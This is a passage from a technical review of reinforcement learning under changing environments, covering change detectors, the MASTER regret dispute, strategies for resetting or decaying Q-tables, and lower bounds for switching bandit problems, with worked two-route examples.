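MORPHIN missed a change in traffic at a simulated road junction. The agent controlled the lights for two lanes and was penalized for long queues and for giving a green light to an empty lane. When traffic increased at episode 3,000, MORPHIN detected the change and recovered quickly, while the baseline did badly for much longer. But MORPHIN did not detect the drop in traffic at episode 8,000. De la Rosa and colleagues explain that the new rewards lay within the range the agent had already seen and did not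 cross the test's threshold.

A Page-Hinkley test compares averages, so it can detect a change even when the new returns lie within the old range. If returns had alternated between 1 and 9 and then settled at 9, the average would have risen from 5 to 9 without any return that hadn't occurred before. The test missed the rise at the junction, perhaps because the rise was too small relative to the threshold or because the test looked only for falls. Both agents' returns improved without any new learning, so nothing prompted MORPHIN to check whether a different policy would now do even better.

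False alarms also reduce reward, because each one resets ε to 1. If ε then shrinks by 1% per episode, the agent makes the equivalent of 100 random choices. In the two-route example before any change, each of these would lose 2.5 in reward on average, for a total of about 250. An ordinary agent with no detector loses only 135 when the left reward falls to 0.

### Earning reward or gathering evidence

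The policy that earns the most reward may be poor at detecting change. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, study this conflict in a simulated warehouse with room for five items. Each morning the agent chooses how many items to order. It earns 8 for each sale, and pays 3 for each item it orders and 2 for each item left over at the end of the day, plus some fixed costs.

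When demand is low, the agent does best by keeping little stock. But if demand then rises, the warehouse sells out and the agent can't tell how many more items it could have sold. With a full warehouse, the agent would see the higher demand, but more stock would go unsold.

The theory expresses this through the information number I, which measures how strongly an average step distinguishes the new environment from the old one. If the agent knows the transition probabilities before and after the change, the average delay of a CUSUM-type test is approximately

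ln(average time to a false alarm) / I

for rare false alarms. The agent's policy affects I because it determines which states and actions the agent observes. In the two-route example, I is zero for a change in the right reward as long as the agent always goes left, so no threshold will make the test work.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect over 10,000 simulated runs. The agent learned a policy by Q-learning, recorded the mean and standard deviation of its rewards, and applied CUSUM to later rewards. When average demand rose from 2 to 4 items a day, CUSUM took 175 days to detect the change under the learned policy and 19 days with a full warehouse. When demand fell from 4 to 1.8, it took 228 days under the learned policy and 96 days with a full warehouse. The false-alarm rate was about 1% or less in each case.

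Their proposed agent uses two thresholds. Below the lower one, it follows its learned policy. If W rises above the lower threshold, the agent suspects a change and fills the warehouse, without updating its table, until W either falls back or crosses the upper threshold. In the second case, it resets the table and learns again. These are the results when demand fell from 4 to 1.8, with reward discounted and counted from the moment of the change:

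| Agent | Average delay in days | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | – | −3,210 |
| One threshold | 227 | 185 |
| Two thresholds | 145 | 264 |
| Knows when the change happens | 0 | 424 |

Most of the benefit came from having any detector. Over the whole run, the second threshold raised the total reward by less than 1%, from 8,310 to 8,376. In a warehouse with room for seven items, where demand fell from 6 to 2.5, the second threshold cut the delay from 139 to 63 days and raised the reward after the change from 521 to 603.

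Tuning the detector might have helped more than changing the policy. The agents in the table used a tolerance of 0.92 standard deviations. Lowering it to 0.7 cut the delay under the learned policy from 228 to 53 days, with about the same false-alarm rate. That is shorter than the 96-day delay with a full warehouse and the original tolerance. A better tolerance would probably have narrowed the gap between the two agents.

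The method also requires the designer to know in advance which policy reveals changes fastest, which is easy to guess for a warehouse but not for tasks in general. The agent also needs some sign of a change before it starts to gather evidence. In the two-route example, if the reward on the right route rises, W stays at zero on every left trip, so the agent would never start.

### DARLING and scheduled probing

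An agent can avoid this problem by gathering evidence on a fixed schedule, whether or not it suspects a change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, April 2026) proposes such a method, which can be added to any learning algorithm designed for a fixed environment. The paper also proves lower bounds on the regret of any such agent.

DARLING works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. In most episodes, the base learner acts and learns as usual. At regular intervals there is a probing episode, in which the agent chooses every action uniformly at random. It uses the results only for detection, as follows:

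1. For each combination of state, action and step number, the agent adds the reward it received to a reward history.
2. For the same combination, it keeps a separate history for each possible next state, and adds a 1 if that state followed and a 0 if it did not.
3. After each addition, it tests whether the average of that history has shifted.
4. If any test raises an alarm, the agent resets the base learner and empties all the histories.

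The agent doesn't learn from probing episodes because the base learner's guarantees generally assume that the learner chose its own actions. A plain Q-learner could learn from these episodes, since its update is the same whether an action was greedy or random.

The tests don't need a known baseline. For every point at which a history could be split in two, the test compares the averages before and after. In the version that the experiments used, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it raises an alarm if at some split

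n₁ kl(m₁, m) + n₂ kl(m₂, m) ≥ ln(n^(3/2) √T)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples before and after the split, m₁ and m₂ are the averages of those samples, n and m are the number and average of all the samples, and T is the total number of episodes. The function kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how poorly an average of q fits data with an average of p.

Suppose the reward for going right in the two-route example rises from 5 to 20, or from 0.25 to 1 after scaling. If T = 50,000 and the agent has 50 samples of the old reward, the test raises an alarm on the tenth sample of the new one, when the left side of its inequality reaches 11.58 and the right side is 11.55. If one episode in every 50 is a probe and half the probes go right, collecting ten samples takes about 1,000 episodes. An ε-greedy agent that gave up the same amount of reward to exploration would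 have ε = 0.02 and take about 2,100 episodes to switch routes. DARLING detects the change before the ε-greedy agent would switch, but then has to relearn the task from the beginning.

Because the schedule doesn't depend on the current policy, DARLING can detect changes for the better as well as for the worse. The separate tests also catch changes in dynamics that don't affect the rewards. However, testing so many histories raises the chance of a false alarm, so each test needs a high threshold.

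DARLING's guarantee of near-optimal regret depends on two main assumptions. Random actions must reach every state, at every step of the episode, with at least some minimum probability. Changes must also be far enough apart for the agent to collect the samples it needs. The first assumption is hard to meet in a large maze. If a shortcut takes five particular moves in a row and there are four actions, a probing episode has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing it from the right starting point. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has a chance of only about 1 in 100 million, but even with probing, the agent needs thousands of probing episodes to collect a few samples.

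Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on five tabular tasks and five larger ones in which feature vectors represent states and actions. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes. In some runs the environment changed abruptly at random times, an average of up to 659 times per run, and in others it drifted. DARLING earned the most reward in all the tests with abrupt changes and still performed well under drift. Almost all of these tests violated the paper's assumptions, so DARLING doesn't seem to need those assumptions to perform well.

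It is less clear that the detector was responsible. The experiments set the share of probing episodes by a formula from the paper's theory:

√(kSAH) / (2√T (ln T)²)

S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, and k starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each restart. For a task with 20 states, four actions and ten steps, the formula gives one probing episode in about 1,850, or 27 in the whole run. Those 27 episodes would provide 270 samples for 800 combinations of state, action and step, almost certainly too few for any test to raise an alarm. Either the agent probed more often in the experiments than the printed formula specifies, or most of the advantage came from something else, such as a better base learner. In the feature-vector tasks, the choice of what to probe made little difference to the results, which would also be consistent with a detector that rarely raises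 an alarm.

### The dispute over MASTER

The main alternative to DARLING is MASTER, which Wei and Luo (2021) designed for the same purpose in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*. MASTER starts fresh copies of the learner at random times. These copies explore widely because they have no old preferences, which helps MASTER detect when a policy that the learner now neglects has improved.

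MASTER divides time into blocks and schedules copies of a base learner within each block. The copies have many different lengths, and short ones are more frequent than long ones. For example, if the base learner's average regret shrinks as one over the square root of time, a block of 1,024 rounds (episodes, in episodic tasks) would contain about eight copies of 16 rounds each. In each round, the shortest scheduled copy makes the decision while the others pause.

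Every copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward. MASTER restarts if a copy's reward exceeds the lowest of these estimates by a set margin, which suggests that something has improved. It also restarts if rewards since the start of the block fall too far below the estimates, a sign that something may have got worse. Wei and Luo derived a regret bound proportional to √(LT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where L is the number of stable periods and T is the number of rounds. MASTER doesn't need L as an input.

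The margins turn out to be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated that the margin for detecting an improvement is always at least

54 (log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T

For a run of a million rounds, the test for improvements has a margin of 15.6, although rewards in this setting can't exceed 1. The margin doesn't fall below 1 until T, the number of rounds, reaches about 1.24 billion, so the test can't raise an alarm in any shorter run. The test for shortfalls has a margin one-third as wide, so by the same arithmetic it could first raise an alarm in a run of about 80 million rounds.

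These are the most favourable cases, and the requirement rises with the base learner's error bound. It is 143 billion rounds with the bound Wei and Luo use for a choice between just two actions in a single state. Gerogiannis and colleagues put it at more than 10¹⁹ episodes for the episodic tasks in *DARLING*, which would take over 300 million years at a thousand episodes per second.

Without working tests, MASTER still starts fresh copies at random, so it behaves much like an agent that restarts at random times. In simulations with a single state and abrupt changes, methods with a dedicated change detector consistently earned more than MASTER. Like the tests, MASTER's regret bound is useful only in very long runs. With all constants included, the bound exceeds T, the number of rounds, for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, and no agent can lose more than 1 per round anyway.

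The argument about the margins leaves open whether the bound is correct for extremely long runs. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues dispute this too, citing an error in the proof. One step of the proof counts how long MASTER takes to start a copy of the right length after a change. It treats each opportunity as an independent draw with a fixed probability, given that the current block is still running. But a block ends when a test raises an alarm, which depends on the copies MASTER has started, so they argue that the draws are not independent given that the block is still running. They doubt that the proof can be easily repaired, and believe that the bound could be invalid unless someone proves it in a completely different way.

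This objection may have an answer. Whether a block is still running at a given moment depends only on copies that started earlier, and the draw for a copy starting at that moment is independent of those, so knowing that the block is still running would not change the probability. This would not be a full repair, because another condition in the same step involves the estimate from whichever copy is active at that moment, and a new copy can change that estimate.

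Wei and Luo don't appear to have published a reply. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), which Luo co-wrote, uses a variant of MASTER with a different test for improvements, but it came out before the criticism and changed the test to accommodate correction terms in a new base learner. The objection to the proof remains unsettled. It doesn't affect the calculation of the margins, which follows directly from MASTER's published thresholds.

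## Should the table be kept, cleared or partly forgotten?

After a change, an agent can keep its Q-table and let new experience correct it, as MORPHIN does, or it can reset some or all of the entries to a starting value. Resetting an entry replaces a stale value with a guess, which may be even further from the truth. Störck and colleagues compare these two errors in their analysis of a method that continually forgets a little.

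### A criterion for forgetting

At each time step, their method picks a state at random, whether or not the agent has been there recently, and moves all of that state's action values towards a fixed baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + ηb

The forgetting rate η lies between 0 and 1. After τ of these updates and no ordinary ones, an entry keeps a share (1 − η)^τ of its old value and takes the rest from the baseline. Its error is therefore

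(1 − η)^τ × (old value − true value now) + (1 − (1 − η)^τ) × (b − true value now)

Let S be the largest error the old value could have by now, which is its error at the last ordinary update plus the most the true value could have moved since. Let D be the distance between the baseline and the true value. The error is then at most

D + (1 − η)^τ (S − D)

This bound is smallest with complete forgetting (η = 1) if S is larger than D, and with no forgetting (η = 0) if S is smaller. Because S grows while an entry goes without updates, the better choice can change from keeping the entry to forgetting it. Suppose an entry was off by 0.2 at its last update, true values move by up to 0.01 per step, and the baseline is 3 away from the true value. Complete forgetting gives the smaller bound after 280 steps without an update. In practice the agent doesn't know D, so Störck and colleagues use a rate between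 the two extremes.

The all-or-nothing answer applies to the bound, which ignores the direction of the errors. If the old value is too low and the baseline is too high, a mixture of the two can be more accurate than either. For example, with an old value of 4.05, a baseline of 20 and a true value of 16.2, keeping 24% of the old value gives almost exactly the true value.

In the two-route example, the criterion leads to different choices for different entries. The table shows the two entries at the start cell for baselines of 0 and 20, where 20 is the highest reward in the example.

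| Change and entry | Stored value | True value | Error if kept | Error if set to 0 | Error if set to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left reward falls to 0: go left | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 20 |
| Left reward falls to 0: go right | 4.05 | 4.05 | 0 | 4.05 | 15.95 |
| Right reward rises to 20: go left | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 11.9 |
| Right reward rises to 20: go right | 4.05 | 16.2 | 12.15 | 16.2 | 3.8 |

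With a baseline of 0, the agent should forget only the value of going left, and only after the left reward has fallen. With a baseline of 20, it should forget only the value of going right, and only after the right reward has risen.

### A smaller error is not always a better choice

The criterion minimises the error in an entry, but the agent's behaviour depends on which entry is highest. After the reward on the right has risen to 20, changing the value of going right from 4.05 to 8 would cut its error by a third, yet the agent would still go left. Changing the value to 24 instead would leave about the same error as changing it to 8, but the agent would go right on its next trip.

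Setting the entry to 0 makes the improvement harder to find because it strengthens the agent's existing preference for going left. With α = 0.1, the agent needs 22 exploratory trips to the right before it switches, compared with 21 if it had kept the old value. Setting all three entries on the right route to 0 raises the number to 27.

A high value works because it leads the agent to collect the missing evidence. Setting the start cell's entry for going right to 20 makes the agent go right at once. With α = 0.1, the entry never drops below 9.5 while the new reward propagates back through the corridor, so the agent never returns to the left route. With α = 1, raising that one entry would produce only one trip, because the first update would replace it with 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so the other two entries would have to be raised as well.

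Clearing the whole table also removes the lead of the route the agent used to prefer. If every entry is 0, the agent chooses its route at random until it has taken one of them three times, which is when some reward first reaches the start cell. It prefers that route from then on, so it has about an even chance of settling on the worse one. Clearing to zero worked better in the Fisherman's Folly, where the penalty for each move made zero an optimistic estimate.

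The next table gives the average reward the agent loses before it settles on the best route, with α = 0.1 and a reset at the moment of the change. The figures exclude the steady loss from random exploration.

| Response | Left reward falls to 0 | Right reward rises to 20 | Nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the table, ε = 0.1 | 135 | 3,990 | 0 |
| Set every entry to 0, ε = 0.1 | 15 | about 2,500 | about 1,200 |
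| Set every entry to 20, ε = 0 | 195 | 150 | 175 |

Resetting the table to zeros works best when the route the agent used to prefer has become much worse, because the agent then has nothing to unlearn. But if nothing has changed, half of these resets leave the agent on the worse route for about 500 episodes. Resetting to high values sets the agent back by roughly the same amount in all three cases, because it has to test both routes whatever has happened.

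### Forgetting a little all the time

Constant decay needs no alarm or schedule, but it shrinks correct values too. Suppose every entry in the two-route example moves 1% of the way towards 0 after each episode, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. The agent updates the left route in nearly every episode, so the value of going left from the start cell only falls from 8.1 to about 6. The right route gets one update in twenty episodes, which is too few to offset the decay. If the right reward rises to 20, the value of going right still averages less than 1, and in practice the agent never switches. Without decay, a Q-learner would have switched after about 420 episodes.

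With a baseline of 20, the same decay makes neglected actions more attractive. An agent that never explores at random would return to the right corridor after about 50 episodes. Each trip corrects only a tenth of the error, so the agent keeps going back. In the long run it goes right on about a third of its trips, even if the reward there is still 5. A slower decay would make these trips less frequent, but the agent would take longer to discover any improvement.

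Störck and colleagues tested their method on neural-network agents, using six tasks that changed during training and ten runs per task. Adding the decay raised the average return on all six. In a pole-balancing task where the motor force weakened, the average return rose from 99 to 394. The decay also did better on all six than resetting the network at regular intervals. It had the best average rank of the methods tested, but the difference was not statistically significant. PPO, a standard method that learns only from recent experience, had the highest return on three of the tasks.

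Forgetting outdated values cannot explain all of this improvement, because the decay also improved learning on all but one of the tasks in which nothing changed. The researchers found that the ordinary network greatly overestimated some values, which decay would correct even in a fixed environment. A table stores each value separately, with no network to distort it, so a tabular agent might benefit less from decay.

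### Restarting on a schedule

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combines high starting values with regular restarts. Its algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and rewards between 0 and 1. It divides the run into epochs and starts each one by setting every table entry to the most reward the agent could still collect in the episode. In a five-step episode, that is 5 for an action at the first step and 1 for an action at the last.

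The agent then always takes the action with the highest value. It still explores because an action it has seldom tried keeps a high value, and because the updates add a bonus that shrinks as samples accumulate. Within an epoch, an update can lower an entry but never raise it; only a restart can do that. If an action becomes better after its value has come down, the agent cannot learn this until the next restart.

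The number of epochs is

D = Δ^(2/3) T^(1/3) / (S^(1/3) A^(1/3) H^(2/3))

where Δ is the variation budget for rewards and transitions together, T is the total number of steps, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The powers come from balancing two losses. Relearning after D restarts costs an amount that grows with √(DT), while acting on outdated values between restarts costs an amount that grows with ΔT/D. The two are in balance when D is proportional to Δ^(2/3) T^(1/3). An environment that changes eight times as much needs four times as many restarts. With eight times as many states, the agent should restart half as often, because it has more to relearn each time.

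For example, with five states, five actions, five-step episodes, 50,000 steps and a total variation of 15, the formula gives 26 epochs, or a restart about every 380 episodes. Mao and colleagues prove that dynamic regret then grows at most in proportion to (SAΔ)^(1/3) H T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If Δ is fixed, the average loss per step shrinks in longer runs. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, so the time between restarts stays the same and the bound on the average loss doesn't shrink.

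A scheduled restart loses a lot of reward when nothing has changed. In the two-route example, setting every entry to 20 loses 175 each time. Suppose the reward on the right will rise after about 10,000 episodes and the agent relies on restarts alone to discover this. The best interval between restarts is about 590 episodes, which gives a total loss of about 6,100, compared with about 6,500 for the best ε-greedy agent that keeps its table. Restarts would have a larger advantage where an improvement lies several unfamiliar steps away, since high values along the whole route can draw the agent through it.

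The first version of RestartQ-UCB also added a bonus based on how much the environment would change within each epoch, which a designer rarely knows. Mao and colleagues show that the regret bound stays the same without this bonus, because it raises the estimates for all actions equally and so leaving it out barely affects their order.

The designer still has to know the total variation to set the number of epochs. A second algorithm, Double-Restart Q-UCB, removes this requirement by trying different restart frequencies in successive phases and favouring those that yield the most reward. This adds a term to the regret bound that grows with T^(3/4), faster than the original T^(2/3). In the 50,000-step example, the agent would have 20 phases to compare eight frequencies, so it could try each one only two or three times.

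### Smaller restarts, and fewer of them

Nonaka and colleagues point out that RestartQ-UCB is wasteful because it discards everything the agent has learned and restarts whether or not anything has changed. They propose three modifications.

A partial restart raises each entry only as far as the true value could have risen. Nonaka and colleagues prove that between any two episodes in an epoch, no optimal value moves by more than

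Δ_r + ½ Δ_p V

where Δ_r and Δ_p are the variation budgets for rewards and transition probabilities. V is the highest optimal value at any later step, in whichever of the two episodes it is lower. The factor of ½ arises because any probability that moves to one next state must come from another. Mao and colleagues had used the looser limit Δ_r + HΔ_p.

Adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't change their order, but it makes the agent recheck the actions that may have become the best. Suppose values at the start cell of the two-route example can have changed by at most 3. The partial restart raises the value of going left to 11.1 and the value of going right to 7.05. The agent goes left, and if the left reward is unchanged, that value settles back to 8.1. It remains above 7.05, so the agent never tries the right corridor, which can't have become the better one.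 If values can have changed by up to 6, the restart raises the value of going right to 10.05, and the agent tries the right corridor as soon as the value of going left falls below that.

The method assumes that the agent's learned values have not dropped below the lowest true value during the epoch. It also needs a good estimate of the variation budgets. If the designer overestimates the budgets to be safe, a partial restart becomes much like a full one.

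An adaptive restart happens only when the agent expects it to pay. The agent first measures how many episodes it took to learn, and uses that number as the length of a window. It then records the reward from the first window (r_L), the best window so far (r_B) and the current window (r_C). With n windows left in the run, it restarts if

n × r_C < r_L + (n − 1) × r_B

The left side is what the agent expects to earn if it carries on. The right side is what it would earn if it restarted, spent one window relearning and then matched its previous best. For example, suppose the agent in the two-route task earned 700 in its first 100 episodes and has since earned 1,000 in every 100. With ten windows left, it restarts if its earnings in the current window fall below 970. If the left reward drops to 0, they do so in the fourth episode after the change.

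The rule doesn't account for noise, and it is strictest early in the run. With 100 windows left, the limit in this example is 997, so a few unlucky episodes could trigger a restart. The rule also assumes that relearning will restore the old level of reward. If the left reward falls from 10 to 6, going left is still best, but the agent restarts anyway and gains nothing.

A selective restart changes only the entries that led to a surprise. In the published pseudocode, the agent compares the latest evidence for an action with the evidence from its previous visit. If the difference is at least as large as the bound on how far optimal values can move, the agent raises or lowers the entries along the routes that lead there to match. Earlier entries on a path can then reflect the change without the agent repeating the trip once for each step. The size of the adjustment is an unproven heuristic.

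Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods in two kinds of environment, with five runs per test. The first, RandomMDP, has five states and five actions. Its rewards and transitions are randomly generated and move towards a random target, which is replaced with a new one each time they reach it. In the second, a "combination lock", the agent first enters one of two locks and must then choose the correct action at every step, because a wrong action leads to a dead end. The reward for reaching the end is 1 in one lock and 0.25 in the other. In the abrupt version, the two rewards swap every 1,001 episodes. In the gradual version, the chance that an action leads to a particular lock shifts a little every episode.

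| Method | Environment | Reduction in dynamic regret compared with RestartQ-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Partial and adaptive restarts | RandomMDP | 74% |
| Partial and adaptive restarts | Combination lock, abrupt | 45% |
| Selective restarts | Combination lock, abrupt | 91% |

In RandomMDP, most of the difference came from the timing. The settings were the same as in the 50,000-step example above, so the formula gave a restart about every 380 episodes, and the agent was usually still earning the most it could when it restarted. In the combination lock, partial restarts avoid a lot of unnecessary optimism. The start cell's value for entering the worse lock is about 0.25, and one swap can raise it by at most 0.75. A partial restart therefore sets it to about 1, whereas a full restart sets it to 5.

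The 91% figure doesn't measure the effect of selective restarts alone, because that agent also used a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, which explores by keeping 20 randomised sets of estimates. The agent was almost optimal for thousands of episodes and then began to drift away from the best policy, and the researchers have not explained why.

The abrupt lock also suits an agent that monitors its own reward, because each swap cuts the reward for its usual lock from 1 to 0.25. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive restarts would miss a change that leaves the agent's reward rate intact. They suggest adding widely spaced scheduled restarts, which would occasionally give the agent a chance to find better options created by such changes.

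### Keeping old values after a small change

Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, make a case for keeping the old values if the environment has changed only slightly. They assume that rewards stay the same and never exceed R in size. For each action, they add up the changes in the probabilities of all possible next states. If this sum is never more than η (here a measure of change, not a forgetting rate), no optimal Q-value moves by more than

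γηR / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 90η. All values in such a task lie between −10 and 10, so they can differ by at most 20, and the limit is informative only if η is below about 0.22. In one of Pettet and colleagues' examples, an agent crossing a frozen lake at first always moves in the direction it chooses. After the ice becomes more slippery, it does so only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. This gives η = 4/3 and a limit of 120, which is too large to be informative. They describe the limit as loose, and old values may often be more accurate than it guarantees.

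Their method scores each action by a weighted average of its old Q-value and a fresh estimate, which the agent gets by searching ahead in an up-to-date simulator. In their experiments, when there was little time to search, this average did better than either the old values or the search alone. The argument for keeping the table still applies to an ordinary Q-learning agent, but that agent has no such simulator and so can't correct its table this way.

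### Separate tables for conditions that return

If the same conditions keep coming back, such as rush-hour and night-time traffic, clearing the table throws away values that will be correct again. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* proposes Context Q-learning, which keeps one Q-table for each condition. A change detector monitors the sequence of states and rewards. When it signals a change, the agent stops updating the current table and switches to the next one, whose values are unchanged since it was last used. An environment that alternates between two conditions needs only two tables, however many times it switches.

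The agent must be given the order in which the conditions occur, but not their rewards or dynamics. A detection error can therefore have lasting effects. If conditions A and B alternate and the detector misses a change from A to B, the agent trains table A on data from B. When A returns and the detector raises an alarm, the agent switches to table B, and it keeps using the wrong table until another detection error corrects the mismatch. In tests with five states and five actions, the detector raised no false alarms but missed a quarter of the changes. It missed none in the larger tasks.

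The researchers compared Context Q-learning with an ordinary Q-learner on randomly generated tasks:

| Test | Context Q-learning | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| One change in 2,000 steps | 366 | 287 |
| Three changes in 4,000 steps, alternating between two conditions | 946 | 867 |

In the first test no condition returned, so the advantage of 79 can't have come from reusing old values. It probably arose because Context Q-learning began the second condition with an empty table instead of a misleading one. In the second test both conditions returned, yet the advantage was no larger. These averages varied a good deal between runs, but they support starting afresh more clearly than storing old tables. Learning was also slow compared with the length of the tests. In the first test, an agent that already knew the best policy for each condition, and only had to detect the change, earned 539.

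Separate tables should help more when the agent has time to learn each condition well. In the two-route example, suppose the left reward alternates between 10 and 0. An agent with one table and ε = 0.1 can take more than 400 episodes to return to the left route after its reward recovers. An agent with two tables would only have to detect the recovery. If the rewards aren't noisy, one exploratory trip to the left could be enough, and the agent would wait 20 episodes on average to make one.

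An agent could instead create a new table whenever none of its existing ones fits the data. It would not need to know the order of the conditions, but it might create too many tables. RL-CD, which works this way with learned models, produced more than four models in the same tests when the environment had changed only once.

### Raising every value a little at each step

Kumar and colleagues study optimistic Q-learning, which never clears the table. At every time step, after the standard Q-learning update, it adds a small constant ζ to every entry. The agent always takes the greedy action. The standard updates keep moving the values of the actions it takes often back towards their true values, while the values of neglected actions rise until the agent tries them again. The effect resembles the exploration bonus in Dyna-Q+, but the agent needs no model and no record of when it last tried each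 action.

In the two-route example with α = 0.1 and ζ = 0.001, the agent goes right about once every 51 episodes while the right reward is 5. After the reward rises to 20, it needs about eight trips to the right, spread over roughly 275 episodes, before it switches permanently. An ε-greedy agent that goes right equally often before the change needs 21 trips and about 1,070 episodes. The increment speeds up the switch because it keeps the value of going right just below that of going left, so a small increase is enough to change the agent's choice. With a larger ζ, the agent finds improvements sooner but loses more reward in a stable environment. With ζ = 0.01, it would go right on about one trip in six even if nothing ever changed.

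Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a task with ten states and three actions. At each step, each action's transition probabilities had a small chance of being replaced with new random ones, and only reaching a goal state brought a reward. When the environment changed faster, the agent did best with more exploration (a higher ζ), but the best step size, which controls how fast values are updated, was 0.2 at both rates of change they tried, which they found a little surprising.

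### What each response costs

When a change lowers the reward on the agent's usual route, keeping the table is often good enough. In the two-route example, clearing the table to zero at exactly the right moment gains 120 in reward compared with keeping it, but clearing it on a false alarm loses about 1,200. A reset makes more sense when the change has made most of the table wrong, or when a long path would make correction slow. The amount of relearning grows with the number of states and actions, so if a change affects only one part of a large table, a partial or selective restart avoids unnecessary relearning.

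The agent has to give up some reward to check whether anything has improved elsewhere. Scheduled optimistic restarts concentrate this loss in short periods of relearning, which suits abrupt changes separated by long stable periods. A constant increment spreads the loss over the whole run, which suits an environment that keeps changing gradually. Restarts triggered by a drop in reward avoid the loss but miss the improvement. Keeping a separate table for each condition is worthwhile only if conditions return and the agent can tell which one it is in, and each extra table takes up as much memory as the original.

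Some changes are too frequent to be worth following. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses between two coins and earns 1 for each toss that lands heads. The first coin lands heads 80% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but at each step it may be replaced by a new coin chosen the same way. If the chance of replacement is 0.1%, the agent should keep checking the second coin, because one that always lands heads lasts for 1,000 steps on average. If the chance is 99.9%, the result of one toss barely helps predict the next, and the agent should ignore the second coin. It should do so whenever the chance is above 25%, because a coin that always lands heads is then replaced too soon to make up for the reward lost in finding it.

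## What can no learner avoid after a change?

A better method would avoid some of the losses described so far. No learner can avoid the others, because it must give up reward or computing time to find out how the environment has changed. To prove that a loss is unavoidable, researchers have to show that every rule for choosing actions does badly in at least one environment.

### Limits of one algorithm

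Much of this theory uses bandit problems, which have a single state and K actions. A standard method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. Garivier and Moulines (2011), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, analyse two versions of UCB that forget old rewards.

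In one of their simulations, three actions brought a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. From step 3,000 to step 5,000, the third action's probability was 0.9, and then it returned to 0.4. Plain UCB switched to the third action quickly but took a very long time to go back to the first action after step 5,000. It averages all past rewards, and by the earlier formula for sample averages, after 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, it takes about 8,000 more averaging 0.4 to bring the mean down to 0.5. The versions that forget old rewards went back much sooner, so the delay came from plain averaging.

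No learner can guarantee losses below order √(NKT), where N is the number of stable periods, K the number of actions and T the number of steps. One algorithm comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. Sliding-window UCB, which forgets old rewards by averaging only those from a fixed number of recent steps, does worse. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves a lower bound on its losses that holds for every window length and is higher than the general limit even if the environment changes only once. For methods that forget, the best guarantees that hold however similar the actions are allow losses to grow as T^(2/3). Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

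### The price of rarely checking

Suppose the two-route task runs for 10,000 episodes, and a deterministic agent already knows that the left route gives a reward of 10 and the right route 5. If nothing changes, the agent receives 5 less each time it goes right than it would on the left. Now suppose the right route's reward rises to 20, but only during the longest stretch in which the agent would not have gone right if nothing had changed. The agent sees the same rewards as in the unchanged task, so it makes the same choices and receives 10 less than it could have in every episode of that stretch.

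A rule that goes right nine times loses only 45 if nothing changes, but it leaves a stretch of about 1,000 episodes without a trip right, and can lose about 10,000 if the reward there rises. With 99 trips, the two losses are 495 and about 990. No such rule can keep both below about 700. An agent that goes right every 71 episodes, and switches as soon as it finds the higher reward, keeps both at about that level. The best ε-greedy agent from the earlier calculation loses about 3,200 to exploration over 10,000 unchanged episodes, and about as much again after a lasting improvement. Most of that loss is avoidable, because it comes from exploring at random times and needing 21 trips to change preference.

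Garivier and Moulines prove a general version for noisy rewards. In their fixed environment, action 1 is always the best and action K is worse. In the changed environment, the run consists of M equal periods, and in one of them, chosen at random, action K becomes better than action 1 by δ. The theorem states that

R_changed ≥ C × T / R_fixed

R_fixed and R_changed are the learner's expected regret in the fixed and changed environments. C depends on the reward distributions but not on T. The theorem does not apply to learners that almost never try action K or that try it for a large share of the run.

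The proof relies on the fact that the two environments differ only when the learner tries action K during the special period. Let α be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between K's old and new reward distributions, which measures how much one try reveals on average. A learner that tries K n times in the fixed environment makes about n/M of those tries in a typical period. If αn/M is small, it usually can't tell that anything has changed, so it behaves almost as before. The proof turns this into a lower bound on the loss:

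δ [ (T/M)(1 − √(αn/2M)) − n/M ]

The bound reaches its maximum of roughly 8δT/(27αn) when M is about 9αn/8. Trying K fewer times therefore reduces the loss in the fixed environment but increases it in the changed environment. The theorem's C is larger than this calculation supports, but its stated growth with T is correct.

The next table shows the bound for a million steps, using the probabilities from the simulation. The best action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The neglected action does so with probability 0.4, which rises to 0.9 in the special period. With these probabilities, α ≈ 0.75.

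| Tries of the worse action in the fixed environment | Loss from those tries | Least average loss in the changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | about 15,700 |
| 100 | 10 | about 1,580 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 157 |

The two losses are equal at about 1,250 tries, when each is about 125. No learner can keep both below that level. The level grows in proportion to √T, where T is the length of the run, so it doubles when the run is four times as long.

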